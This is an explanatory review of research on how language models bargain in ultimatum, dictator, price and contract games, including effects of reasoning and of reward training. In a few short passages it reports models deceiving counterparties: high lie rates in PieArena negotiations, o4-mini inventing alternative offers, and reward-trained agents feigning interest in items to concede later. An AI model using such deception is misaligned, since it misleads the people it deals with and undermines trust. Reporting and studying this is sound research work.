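GPT-4's results are difficult to explain as any kind of preference. It gave away nearly half the pot when the other player had no say, but offered 23% when a refusal would have left it with nothing. A player willing to give nearly half when it doesn't have to has no reason to offer less when the other player can refuse. Kimi K1.5 behaved the same way, with a larger gap between the two amounts.

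The prompt may be responsible for the low offers. Andersen and colleagues wrote their instructions to draw out low offers, and Polachek and colleagues kept the wording. The ultimatum version includes the argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The dictator version also recommends the minimum, with a shorter argument. A model that offers one rupee could therefore be following this advice or its own reasoning.

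DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was one rupee, and Polachek and colleagues report that in its written reasoning it works out how little it can offer without being refused. In one example with a pot of 20 rupees, it wrote that people often refuse less than 20%, considered offering 4 and settled on 5. In another, it went back and forth over which answer was expected, writing "maybe the user wants to see if I understand the game theory solution", and again settled on 5.

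Offers also changed for reasons unrelated to the game. Every prompt opened by telling the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating this instruction near the end raised offers by an estimated 30 percentage points in Kimi K1.5, 21 in Claude Opus 4.5 and 8 in DeepSeek-R1, and lowered them by 7 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's offers didn't change.

The size of the pot also had an erratic effect on the models' offers. The villagers' offers fell steadily from 24% of the smallest pot to 12% of the largest, but among the models only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily. Kimi K1.5 offered 0.5% of 200 rupees, 19% of 2,000 and 0.5% of 20,000, which looks more like a reaction to the particular numbers than to the size of the pot.

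Polachek and colleagues tested only proposers, so their data can't show whether the models that offered little would also have accepted little.

### GPT-4 as responder

In an early test of the responder's role, Bianchi and colleagues offered GPT-4 every amount from 0 to 10 units, 20 times each. It accepted nearly every positive offer, which seemed to match the theory. But GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning, so it might have been repeating a rule it had read.

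They checked this by adding a turn, so that Player 1 made an opening offer, Player 2 replied with its own proposal, and Player 1 made the final decision. If both players care only about their own payoffs, the opening offer doesn't matter, and Player 2 should ask for 9 units and Player 1 should accept the remaining 1. GPT-4 didn't carry the rule over to this longer game. As Player 1, it became less likely to accept as its share shrank.

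The same model therefore looked soft in the standard game and tough in a variant with the same logic. The roles could explain part of the change, since Player 1 began the longer game with all the money and might treat a low offer as a loss. Bianchi and colleagues take the change as a sign that GPT-4 had learned the correct move for the classic game without the reasoning behind it.

Instructions can also make responders more willing to accept offers. In the multi-round ultimatum game in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), responders told to be selfish refused significantly less often than responders told to be fair, as expected from the two-role argument.

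### Paying responders to refuse

A model may accept every offer because it reasoned carefully, memorized a rule or has a habit of saying yes. Changing the payoff for refusing is one way to distinguish these causes. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

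Each model received fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100. A responder that refused got nothing in the ordinary version and a guaranteed 40 points in the variant. To maximize its points, a responder should accept every offer in the ordinary version. In the variant, it should refuse every offer up to 37 and accept 45 and 50, while an offer of 40 gives it the same points either way.

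| What happened to the threshold when refusing paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Sat where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill |
| Moved up, towards that point | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Moved down | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral-7B (50 to 45) |
| Did not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Appeared only in the variant, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Did not exist in the variant | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.1-8B |

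R1-Distill, the only model in the group with reasoning training, refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. People also typically refuse offers below about a third of the pot, so Bin Tareaf thinks Qwen3-32B memorized this threshold.

The count of one in twelve may be slightly harsh. For Qwen3-32B, the threshold appears to be the highest offer the model refused. If the same definition applies to Qwen2.5-7B, its threshold of 40 did not reduce its payoff, because it would earn the same by refusing an offer of 40 as by accepting it.

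Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in all 540 games, whether or not it would have earned points by refusing. It took 10 points over a guaranteed 40 each time it had that choice. Bin Tareaf writes that it did so in every game, but that can't be literally true, because the games covered nine different offers and the offer would have been 10 in only about a ninth of them.

### Why an average refusal rate misleads

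Suppose four imaginary responders each face the nine offers equally often and accept at 40 when refusing pays the same. Their average refusal rates would be:

| Responder | Refusing pays 0 | Refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the payoffs | 0% | 67% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses 30 or less, whatever a refusal pays | 44% | 44% |
| Refuses two offers in three at random | 67% | 67% |

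In the ordinary game, the responder that follows the payoffs looks the same as the one that always says yes. In the variant, it looks the same as the one that refuses at random. A 0% refusal rate alone can't show whether a model is rational, agreeable or unresponsive.

Scoring each decision against the payoffs is of limited use, because a model that refuses every offer would be right on at least six of the nine in the variant. That is a score of at least 67%, above the median of 61% for the twelve models. R1-Distill scored 98%.

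An average refusal rate also depends on which offers the responder sees. Many studies have a model play against a copy of itself, so its refusal rate reflects its habits as a proposer. A model that always offers 50 would almost never refuse, even if it would turn down 40. In Bin Tareaf's original design, seven of nine models never faced an offer between 30 and 40, the only range where a memorized threshold and a calculated one would lead to different decisions. Li and Shirado's minimum acceptable offers avoid this problem, but they come from a single set of payoffs, so the models could have either calculated or remembered them.

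### The same models in both roles

Bin Tareaf also found that, in ordinary games, nine of the twelve models offered 40 to 60 points on average. R1-Distill offered 20, and Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 offered 22.

Qwen3-8B looks like the self-interested player of textbook game theory, since it offers little and accepts everything. But in the variant, it accepts regardless of what it would get by refusing, so its acceptances aren't evidence of strategic reasoning. Gemma-2 also offers little, but in the ordinary game it refuses nearly everything, including equal splits. Neither self-interest nor a dislike of getting less than the other player can explain refusing an equal split. Two copies of Gemma-2 would rarely reach a deal. Both models are chat-tuned and ran without long reasoning, so low offers don't require reasoning training.

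R1-Distill comes closest to reasoning in both roles, but this evidence comes from only one model. It is a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, rather than reinforcement learning. It also completed only part of the experiments, and Bin Tareaf calls the result exploratory. The Qwen3 models have an optional reasoning mode, which Bin Tareaf switched off throughout. Rerunning them with it on would show whether writing out the reasoning is enough to change their thresholds.

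Reasoning doesn't guarantee consistent responses to offers either. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models with reasoning switched on chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost entirely by expected value. A responder who judged offers that way would accept any positive amount. Yet when the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards sadness or disgust, with its reasoning still on, it refused unfair offers more often, as people in those moods do. They steered it by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adjusting its internal activations. With the emotion in the prompt, the model tended to reason calmly about how someone feeling that emotion would choose, then choose that way, often to an extreme degree.

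### Evidence for base models

The nearest evidence for base models comes from an older prompting method. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) presented the game as a record of an experiment on a named person, such as Ms. Olson, and had the model complete it with that person's decision. They compared the probabilities of the valid endings, much as Shapira and colleagues later did with "accept" and "reject", and changed the title and surname to simulate different participants.

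Larger models simulated people more faithfully, and the largest gave results consistent with human studies, in which responders turn down low offers. The decisions also varied with the named person's gender, so the model was estimating what a particular kind of person would do. OpenAI's interface offered both pretrained and instruction-tuned models in 2022, so we can't attribute the result to pretraining alone.

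A base model that copies human responders in this way would refuse offers of 10 or 20 points and look tougher than a reasoning model that accepts them, but without any preference about its own share. Its response would also depend on the document it was completing. It would be likely to refuse 10 points in an experimental record but accept them in a game theory textbook. Giving a base model Bin Tareaf's schedule of offers, with and without the 40 points for refusing, would show whether its threshold responds to payoffs.

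## Do reasoning models concede less when haggling over price and contract terms?

The strongest evidence that reasoning models bargain harder over several rounds of offers comes from OpenAI's o3, which took more of the surplus and closed more deals than four other models. As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any of the others, but it started from a much higher price.

### A high opening price and quick concessions

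In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues had five models buy and sell second-hand and retail goods. Each model played both roles against every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 listings, making 15,000 negotiations. In 400 listings, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal was worth making. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. Models made binding offers through a separate command, so a price mentioned in a chat message never counted as an offer.

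Every model's prompt contained the same bargaining advice, such as opening aggressively and making smaller concessions over time, so the results partly measure how well the models followed good advice. The prompt also instructed the model to write private thoughts before each move, so even the chat-tuned models did some reasoning.

The table gives each model's average surplus share in the 400 listings, on closed deals and with failed negotiations counted as zero:

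| Model | As buyer, closed deals | As buyer, failures as zero | As seller, closed deals | As seller, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. o3 did best in both roles. It closed 98.0% of its deals as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller, so its tougher bargaining didn't lead to fewer agreements.

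Bergemann and colleagues measure a concession as the fraction of its remaining room that a player gives up in one round. A seller with a cost of 100 who asks for 200 has 100 of room, so dropping to 157 is a concession rate of 0.43. On average, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost and conceded at a rate of 0.55, the highest of the five sellers. The others opened at about twice their cost, and Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded at a rate of 0.43. If a seller with a cost of 100 followed each pattern exactly, its prices would be:

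| Seller's pattern | Opening | After one concession | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at 3.04 times cost, concedes at 0.55 | 304 | 192 | 141 | 119 |
| Opens at twice cost, concedes at 0.43 | 200 | 157 | 132 | 119 |

The seller with the higher opening price gives up 185 in total and the other gives up 81, but the first asks for more until the third concession. A buyer who gives in early therefore pays the first seller much more, while one who holds out pays about the same to either. o3's concessions probably varied from round to round, but the example shows how a seller can concede more and still earn more. When o3 was selling, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 11.6% of the surplus as the buyer, while a copy of o3 kept 32.3%.

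Among the buyers, o3 had the lowest concession rate (0.47). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest (0.67), yet it closed the smallest share of deals (86.4%).

It isn't clear that reasoning explains these differences. Bergemann and colleagues label only o3 a reasoning model, but Google's Gemini 2.5 models can also reason at length before answering, and Liang and Xu count Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reasoning model. If the Gemini 2.5 models are counted too, the reasoning models include the two toughest buyers and the softest one. The five models also differ in developer and size, and none was tested with different amounts of reasoning.

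In the other 200 listings, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so any deal would lose money for at least one side. Whether a model respects its own limit depends partly on how hard the other side pushes. When o3 was the buyer, it pushed the seller into a loss-making deal 5.0% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for any other buyer. GPT-4.1 accepted such a deal from o3 in 11.5% of these negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%.

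### Concession timing compared with people

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had haggled over the same house in an earlier experiment. One model, o4-mini, is reasoning-trained, and the other three are chat-tuned. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000, so they had $10,000 to divide. Each model bargained against itself 100 times.

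To describe how offers changed, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers: *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), where *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer. The tanh function makes an S shape, so the offers can start near one level, move quickly and settle near another. The size of *a* controls how sudden the move is, and the fastest part lasts 1.32/|*a*| turns. Their rigidity index is 1 minus the share of the negotiation taken up by that fast part:

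rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns.

If a negotiation lasts six turns and *a* is 1.1, the fast part takes 1.2 turns and the index is 0.8. This player holds firm, makes its concessions in one burst and holds firm again. If *a* is 0.25, the fast part takes 5.3 turns and the index is 0.12, which means the player concedes steadily. These are the results when the two sides negotiated in ordinary language:

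| Player | Median price | Buyer's surplus share at that price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 65% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.22 | 0.74 |

o4-mini was the least rigid seller and the second least rigid buyer, though it should have been the most rigid if reasoning made models hold firm. The results were almost the same when the models exchanged only numbers.

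However, the index measures the timing of concessions and gives little information about their size. A buyer who raises an offer from $225,000 to $226,000 in equal steps would score near 0 despite barely conceding. The two least rigid buyers in the table paid less than the human buyers did. Shah and colleagues also fitted a four-parameter curve to roughly five or six turns per negotiation, so small differences in the index probably mean little.

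The prices are stronger evidence of soft sellers than of soft buyers. Sellers played by o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. But the low prices could also come from tough buyers, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because each model only played against itself.

Shah and colleagues also varied which side had the stronger position by giving it good alternatives and plenty of time. With details of the house in the prompt, two copies of o4-mini settled at $235,000 when the buyer was strong and $226,300 when the seller was strong, the reverse of what we would expect. People adapted smoothly in the main experiment, but they didn't play these versions. The buyer's prompt here also set a target price of $225,000, so buyers who opened at that price may have just been following instructions.

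o4-mini also invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but this rests on four small models from one developer. In the study by Bergemann and colleagues, the more expensive o3 was the best bargainer in both roles.

### A contract game with a known equilibrium

Liang and Xu had the two sides negotiate a quantity as well as a payment. The seller can make goods for 30 each, and the buyer can resell them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), and the seller considers both equally likely. The best order is 80 units if demand is high, with an expected surplus of about 2,160, and 40 units if it is low, with an expected surplus of about 960. As in price bargaining with private limits, a buyer with high demand can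 gain by acting as if demand were low.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 of these negotiations, each lasting up to ten rounds. In the core experiment, each model played 240 games against itself. Each side knew the other's discount factor (δ in Rubinstein's model), which measures patience, and Liang and Xu tested four pairs of these factors.

The models took 2.98 rounds on average to reach agreement, compared with 1.25 in the computed equilibrium. A seller who moves first should make an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, because the seller then learns the demand from the reply. But model sellers asked for about 60 units on average, halfway between the two best quantities.

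The models also split the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. When delay cost the buyer much more than the seller, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but model buyers got 40%. When delay cost the seller more, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 91%, but model buyers got 71%. In all nine models, including the seven that Liang and Xu classify as reasoning models, the stronger side conceded more than the theory predicts.

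Liang and Xu's analysis of the core experiment explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and the discount factors accounted for 90% of that explained variation. Two copies of a model could reach quite different splits under identical conditions.

### Developers and roles

The next table shows the buyer's share when each model played itself. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the two non-reasoning models.

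| Developer | Flagship | Middle tier | Oldest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 38% | GPT-5-mini: 42% | GPT-4o-mini: 40% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 54% | Gemini 3 Flash: 51% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44% | 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91% | Qwen3-32B: 67% | Qwen2.5-14B: 53% | 70% |

The gap between different developers' models is large, but it doesn't match the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-4o-mini falls between OpenAI's two reasoning models. Because each model played itself, Qwen3-Max's buyer's share of 91% could mean it is a hard buyer, a soft seller or both.

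Liang and Xu therefore paired the three flagship models with one another. The table shows the buyer's share for each pairing, with the self-play results on the diagonal. (The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from the averages they report.)

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 selling | Gemini 3 Pro selling | Qwen3-Max selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
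| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max got the most as a buyer and GPT-5.2 the least, whichever model was selling. But all three buyers did best when Qwen3-Max was the seller. Liang and Xu call Gemini 3 Pro the strongest in the matches between developers because it had the highest average against its two rivals (67% as a buyer, 48% as a seller). That average benefits from having Qwen3-Max as an opponent, which Qwen3-Max did not have in those matches.

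The process records are consistent with this. In its first offer as a buyer, Gemini 3 Pro typically claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max mostly responded with its cost plus a small margin and wrote little visible reasoning. Too little reasoning may have made it a soft seller, but it drove the hardest bargains as a buyer.

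Liang and Xu argue that the gap between developers is evidence against a single explanation based on preference tuning. If tuning had made all models favour buyers, they say, the shares should lean the same way for every developer. The gap rules out a uniform effect, but it could still come from differences in how each developer tunes its models. They acknowledge that isolating the cause would require changing the later training while keeping the base model the same.

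A more capable model from the same developer did get better terms. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini in both roles:

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 selling | GPT-5-mini selling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35% | 42% |

GPT-5.2 got more than GPT-5-mini as a buyer, whichever model was selling, and kept more as a seller. Negotiations lasted 0.43 rounds longer on average when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini than when the roles were reversed, and Liang and Xu conclude that GPT-5.2 got better terms by holding out. This is evidence that a stronger model concedes less, but reasoning training alone can't explain the difference, since both are reasoning models.

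### Contracts that lose money

A model sometimes loses money because it miscalculates. Suppose a buyer with low demand orders 60 units at 45 each, for 2,700 in total, with a resale price of 60. It can expect to sell only about 40 of them, so its expected revenue is about 2,395 and its expected loss is about 305. A model that multiplied all 60 units by the resale price would expect revenue of 3,600 and think the deal was profitable.

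Liang and Xu told the models to reject any contract that would lose them money. Both sides followed this rule in 93.5% of agreements. Of the 138 violations, 109 were buyers paying more than their expected revenue and 29 were sellers accepting less than their cost. Loss-making contracts made up 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's agreements, 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, and 2.9% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only reasoning model in the oldest tier. The middle tier averaged 0.6%, and the flagship models never accepted a loss.

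Reasoning probably helps here, because working through the arithmetic reveals the loss. But the two non-reasoning models are also the oldest, and Liang and Xu don't claim to have separated the effect of reasoning from that of age. Qwen3-14B, a newer model with the same number of parameters as Qwen2.5-14B, had a rate of 5.4%, so size alone doesn't explain the older model's high rate.

Accepting losing contracts is a different problem from conceding too readily. A buyer can hold out for several rounds and still sign a bad contract if it miscalculates the expected revenue. GPT-4o-mini took 3.40 rounds on average, compared with 2.68 for GPT-5.2.

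### Changing only the reasoning effort

All the differences so far are between separately trained models. In one test, Liang and Xu changed only the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-5.2. It negotiated 240 times at each of three effort settings, apparently against a copy of itself at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Rounds | Buyer's share | Surplus created | Surplus left after the cost of delay |
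|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 41.4% | 97.2% | 70.7% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 37.9% | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 36.5% | 97.7% | 78.5% |

(The last two columns are percentages of the largest possible surplus.)

Every negotiation ended in a deal. More reasoning made the negotiations faster, so less value was lost to delay, with most of the improvement between low and medium effort. The buyer's share fell slightly, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). The change was at most 5 points, compared with a 17-point range between the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini pairings and a 30-point gap between OpenAI and Alibaba.

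Both sides reasoned more, so if each became tougher, the effects could have cancelled out and left the split unchanged. But two tougher players would normally take longer to agree, and these took less time. The test doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would do if it reasoned more and its opponent didn't. It also doesn't show what happens without any reasoning, because low effort was the minimum.

The effect of reasoning might be steadier bargaining, without a larger share. Liang and Xu also tried versions of the game without messages and with a resale price of 120. Here are the buyer's shares for the OpenAI models in self-play:

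| Version of the game | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.8% | 41.9% | 37.9% |
| Numeric offers only, no messages | 64.1% | 51.3% | 40.5% |
| Resale price of 120 | 67.1% | 50.4% | 40.7% |

GPT-5.2's share hardly changed, while the share of GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, moved by as much as 27 points. GPT-4o-mini's larger shift could be due to its age or its lack of reasoning training.

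At the higher resale price, GPT-4o-mini earned more per negotiation as a buyer than GPT-5.2 did (2,782 against 2,059), even counting GPT-4o-mini's failed and loss-making deals. Liang and Xu infer that a more capable buyer won't necessarily get more for its principal. But each model was buying from a copy of itself, so the result may only show that GPT-4o-mini is a weak seller.

### Knowing what the other side wants

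Long reasoning should help a negotiator work out the other side's priorities and make trades based on them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this with Qwen3-235B, which wrote out its reasoning before every offer, and with DeepSeek-R1.

A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model, interior and warranty. Each cared more about some terms than others. In some conditions, a player also got a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The scores below run from 0 (no better for the player than walking away) to 1 (the player's ideal contract). Each condition had 100 negotiations.

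| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller on average. These averages may leave out failed negotiations, as they do in the second experiment below. If so, counting each failure as 0 removes the buyer's gain (0.57 with neither side informed, 0.56 with only the seller informed), and the seller's average falls further, from 0.39 to 0.31.

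Halfway through a negotiation, more than 70% of an informed buyer's stated beliefs about the seller's main priorities were correct, but the model rarely used such knowledge to get better terms. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior can offer it in return for a higher price. Qwen3's sellers gave buyers the interior or car model they wanted, but the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer had given way instead. Players who moved towards the other side's wishes in a round rarely gained anything on their own priorities.

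The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price. This fits o3's success with high openings, since an extreme opening can sway an opponent that reasons mostly from the first price. o3's strategy might therefore work less well against an opponent that ignores the opening price.

In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues made both sides state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. When both sides had the summary, this requirement raised the share of negotiations without a deal from 13% to 20% and brought the agreements no closer to the best possible ones. The individual offers looked more strategic, but the two sides' plans were often incompatible.

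The results show that a reasoning model can identify a good trade in its reasoning and still make concessions without getting anything in return. They don't show that reasoning makes models concede more, because neither experiment included a non-reasoning model.

### Newer models in business-school exercises

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on negotiation exercises adapted from MBA courses, with up to six rounds of messages. They estimated each model's skill from the share of the surplus it won against the others, after correcting for its role and who spoke first.

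In the price-only exercise, GPT-5 was clearly the best, but Grok 4, another reasoning model, ranked fifth, and o4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, ranked only eighth. Reasoning training therefore doesn't guarantee a larger share, and o4-mini's weak results in the house negotiations are consistent with this.

GPT-5 also negotiated against business-school students who had just taken a negotiation course, playing the buyer in a property sale and either side in a job offer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it matched or outperformed the students in these settings.

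In another exercise, two copies of a model negotiated the terms of a job offer, and both sides could gain by giving way on the issues they cared about less. Pairs of students created 87.4% of the largest possible joint surplus. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, with GPT-5 reaching 96.0%. GPT-4.1 (80.5%), Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (75.4%) did worse. Some reasoning models seem to have an advantage here, but it comes from finding better deals for both sides, so it doesn't show that they concede less.

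Zhu and colleagues then gave the models one module to track the other side's preferences and another to plan each round. With these modules, GPT-4.1 reached 89.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 90.3%, while GPT-5 barely changed. The weaker models seem to gain most from being made to keep notes and plan. In the price exercise, the modules moved Grok 4 up to third place and o4-mini up to sixth, so even reasoning models had not been planning as well as they could without them.

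The trade statements in the car negotiations didn't help Qwen3-235B in this way. This may be because Zhu and colleagues' modules had models plan goals and tactics for a whole round, while Cosentino and colleagues only asked for a single exchange, but the exercises and models also differ.

Some of the newer models also lied often. A language model used as a judge put the lie rate at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models had single-digit or low double-digit rates. Someone using a model that lies often as an agent might get a good price but still face complaints about its lies.

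The 13 models had already passed screening tests, which removed models that agreed to a deal when none was worth making. PieArena therefore compares capable negotiators and provides little evidence of how often weaker ones fail.

### Evidence that reasoning models concede less

The only result that directly supports the claim that reasoning models make smaller concessions is that o3 conceded more slowly than the four other buyers. The rest of the evidence is mixed or addresses a different question.

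| Study | Evidence for smaller concessions | Evidence against | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | o3 conceded least as a buyer | o3 conceded most as a seller, and Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded most as a buyer | Compares different products |
| Shah and colleagues | None | o4-mini's concessions were among the least rigid | One reasoning model, self-play only |
| Liang and Xu | GPT-5.2 held out longer than GPT-5-mini | More reasoning effort shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations and didn't significantly change the split | Never turned reasoning off |
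| Cosentino and colleagues | None | Reasoning models often made concessions without getting anything back | No non-reasoning model |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5 won the largest share on price, which may reflect smaller concessions | o4-mini ranked eighth | Ranks shares, not concessions |

The evidence that reasoning models bargain better is stronger than the evidence that they concede less. The best of them open higher, avoid losing contracts and find more valuable deals, but a negotiator can do all of this while conceding a lot. Even the claim that they bargain better depends on the model, since o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly in some of the same tests.

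None of the five studies compares a model with reasoning on and off. The effort test on GPT-5.2 comes closest. A clearer test would have one model haggle with and without reasoning against the same fixed opponent, in both roles, and record its opening offers, concessions and deal rate. The study that trained a buyer on verifiable rewards included a version of this comparison among its GPT-5.4 baselines.

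## What happens when a model is trained on bargaining rewards?

Reasoning training rewards correct answers to maths and code problems, so any effect on bargaining is a side effect. Developers can also reward bargaining directly. If toughness depends mainly on a model's training objective, that should be clearest in models trained this way.

### A reward for surplus

Bargaining training can use the same learning procedure as reasoning training and change only the score. Preference tuning can favour an answer that a judge finds obliging even if it gives something away, and maths training involves no opponent. A bargaining reward is based on the final price, so every message in the conversation shares one score. A friendly message that gives away $10 reduces the model's surplus by $10, even if a judge would have liked it.

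Suppose a buyer negotiates for the same item four times and captures 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 of the surplus. The group-average rule that Olmo 3 used subtracts the average, 0.25, from each result, so the advantages are −0.25, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.35. Training therefore strengthens only the behaviour from the fourth negotiation, even though the buyer also gained surplus in the second and third.

Unlike the reward for a correct maths answer, the reward for bargaining also depends on the opponent, because a tactic works only on opponents who give in to it.

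### Agents that people walked away from

Researchers trained models on bargaining rewards before chat models existed. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained small neural networks from scratch to imitate these dialogues and found the networks too willing to compromise.

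They tried two remedies. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitator and learned from its own score. When they updated both agents, the language drifted away from human English. The second was planning, in which the agent generated 10 candidates before each message, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the best average score.

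The table gives the average score out of 10, with failed negotiations counted as zero, and the share of negotiations that ended in agreement:

| Agent | Against the imitator: score | Agreed | Against people: score | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

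Tougher agents closed more deals against the imitator, but people often preferred zero points to giving in. The agent with both remedies averaged 8.0 points on the deals it closed with people, compared with 6.2 for the imitator, but it lost so many deals that its overall score was no better. Reinforcement learning alone did worse against people than imitation did.

Lewis and colleagues noticed that the goal-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitator than on people. The agents also learned, without being programmed to, to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them and concede it later.

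### A buyer trained on the price it pays

Liu and colleagues applied the idea to a modern chat-tuned model, Qwen3-30B. Their buyer negotiated over Amazon products for up to six rounds with a seller played by an unchanged copy of the same model. A program intercepted any seller message that broke the format or offered a price below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from those mistakes. The buyer wrote a private thought before each message, but the 300-token limit kept it from reasoning at length.

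If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and the final price is *P*, the reward for a deal is

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|, limited to the range from −1 to 1.

One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer could spend $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. These are the rewards for different outcomes:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Deal at $30 | 0.79 |
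| Deal at $40 | 0.49 |
| Deal at $56 | 0 |
| No deal | 0 |
| Buyer offers more than $56 or breaks the required format | −1 |

Paying the full budget earns the same as walking away, so the buyer has no incentive to close a deal for its own sake. For some products, the budget was below the seller's cost. Any deal in these cases earns −1, so the buyer should quit. Liu and colleagues describe this reward as a graded penalty between −1 and 0, but the seller can't go below its cost, and the formula then gives −1 or less.

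Before training, the buyer usually opened close to its budget. Training then ran for 60 updates, each based on 512 negotiations (eight for each of 64 products), and Liu and colleagues divide it into four phases:

1. Up to update 12, the buyer learned to open much lower, and its reward rose. It also soon stopped offering more than its budget.
2. Between updates 12 and 20, its openings became so low that sellers walked away. The deal rate fell to its lowest point, conversations grew longer, and the reward stalled because a few excellent deals couldn't make up for the many failures.
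3. Between updates 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered.
4. From update 30, its openings fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90%.

The group-average rule can explain how the buyer got out of the deadlock. If three of four attempts fail and the fourth captures 0.9 of the surplus, the average is about 0.23. An attempt that captures 0.5 of the surplus would beat that average, so training would start to favour moderate offers.

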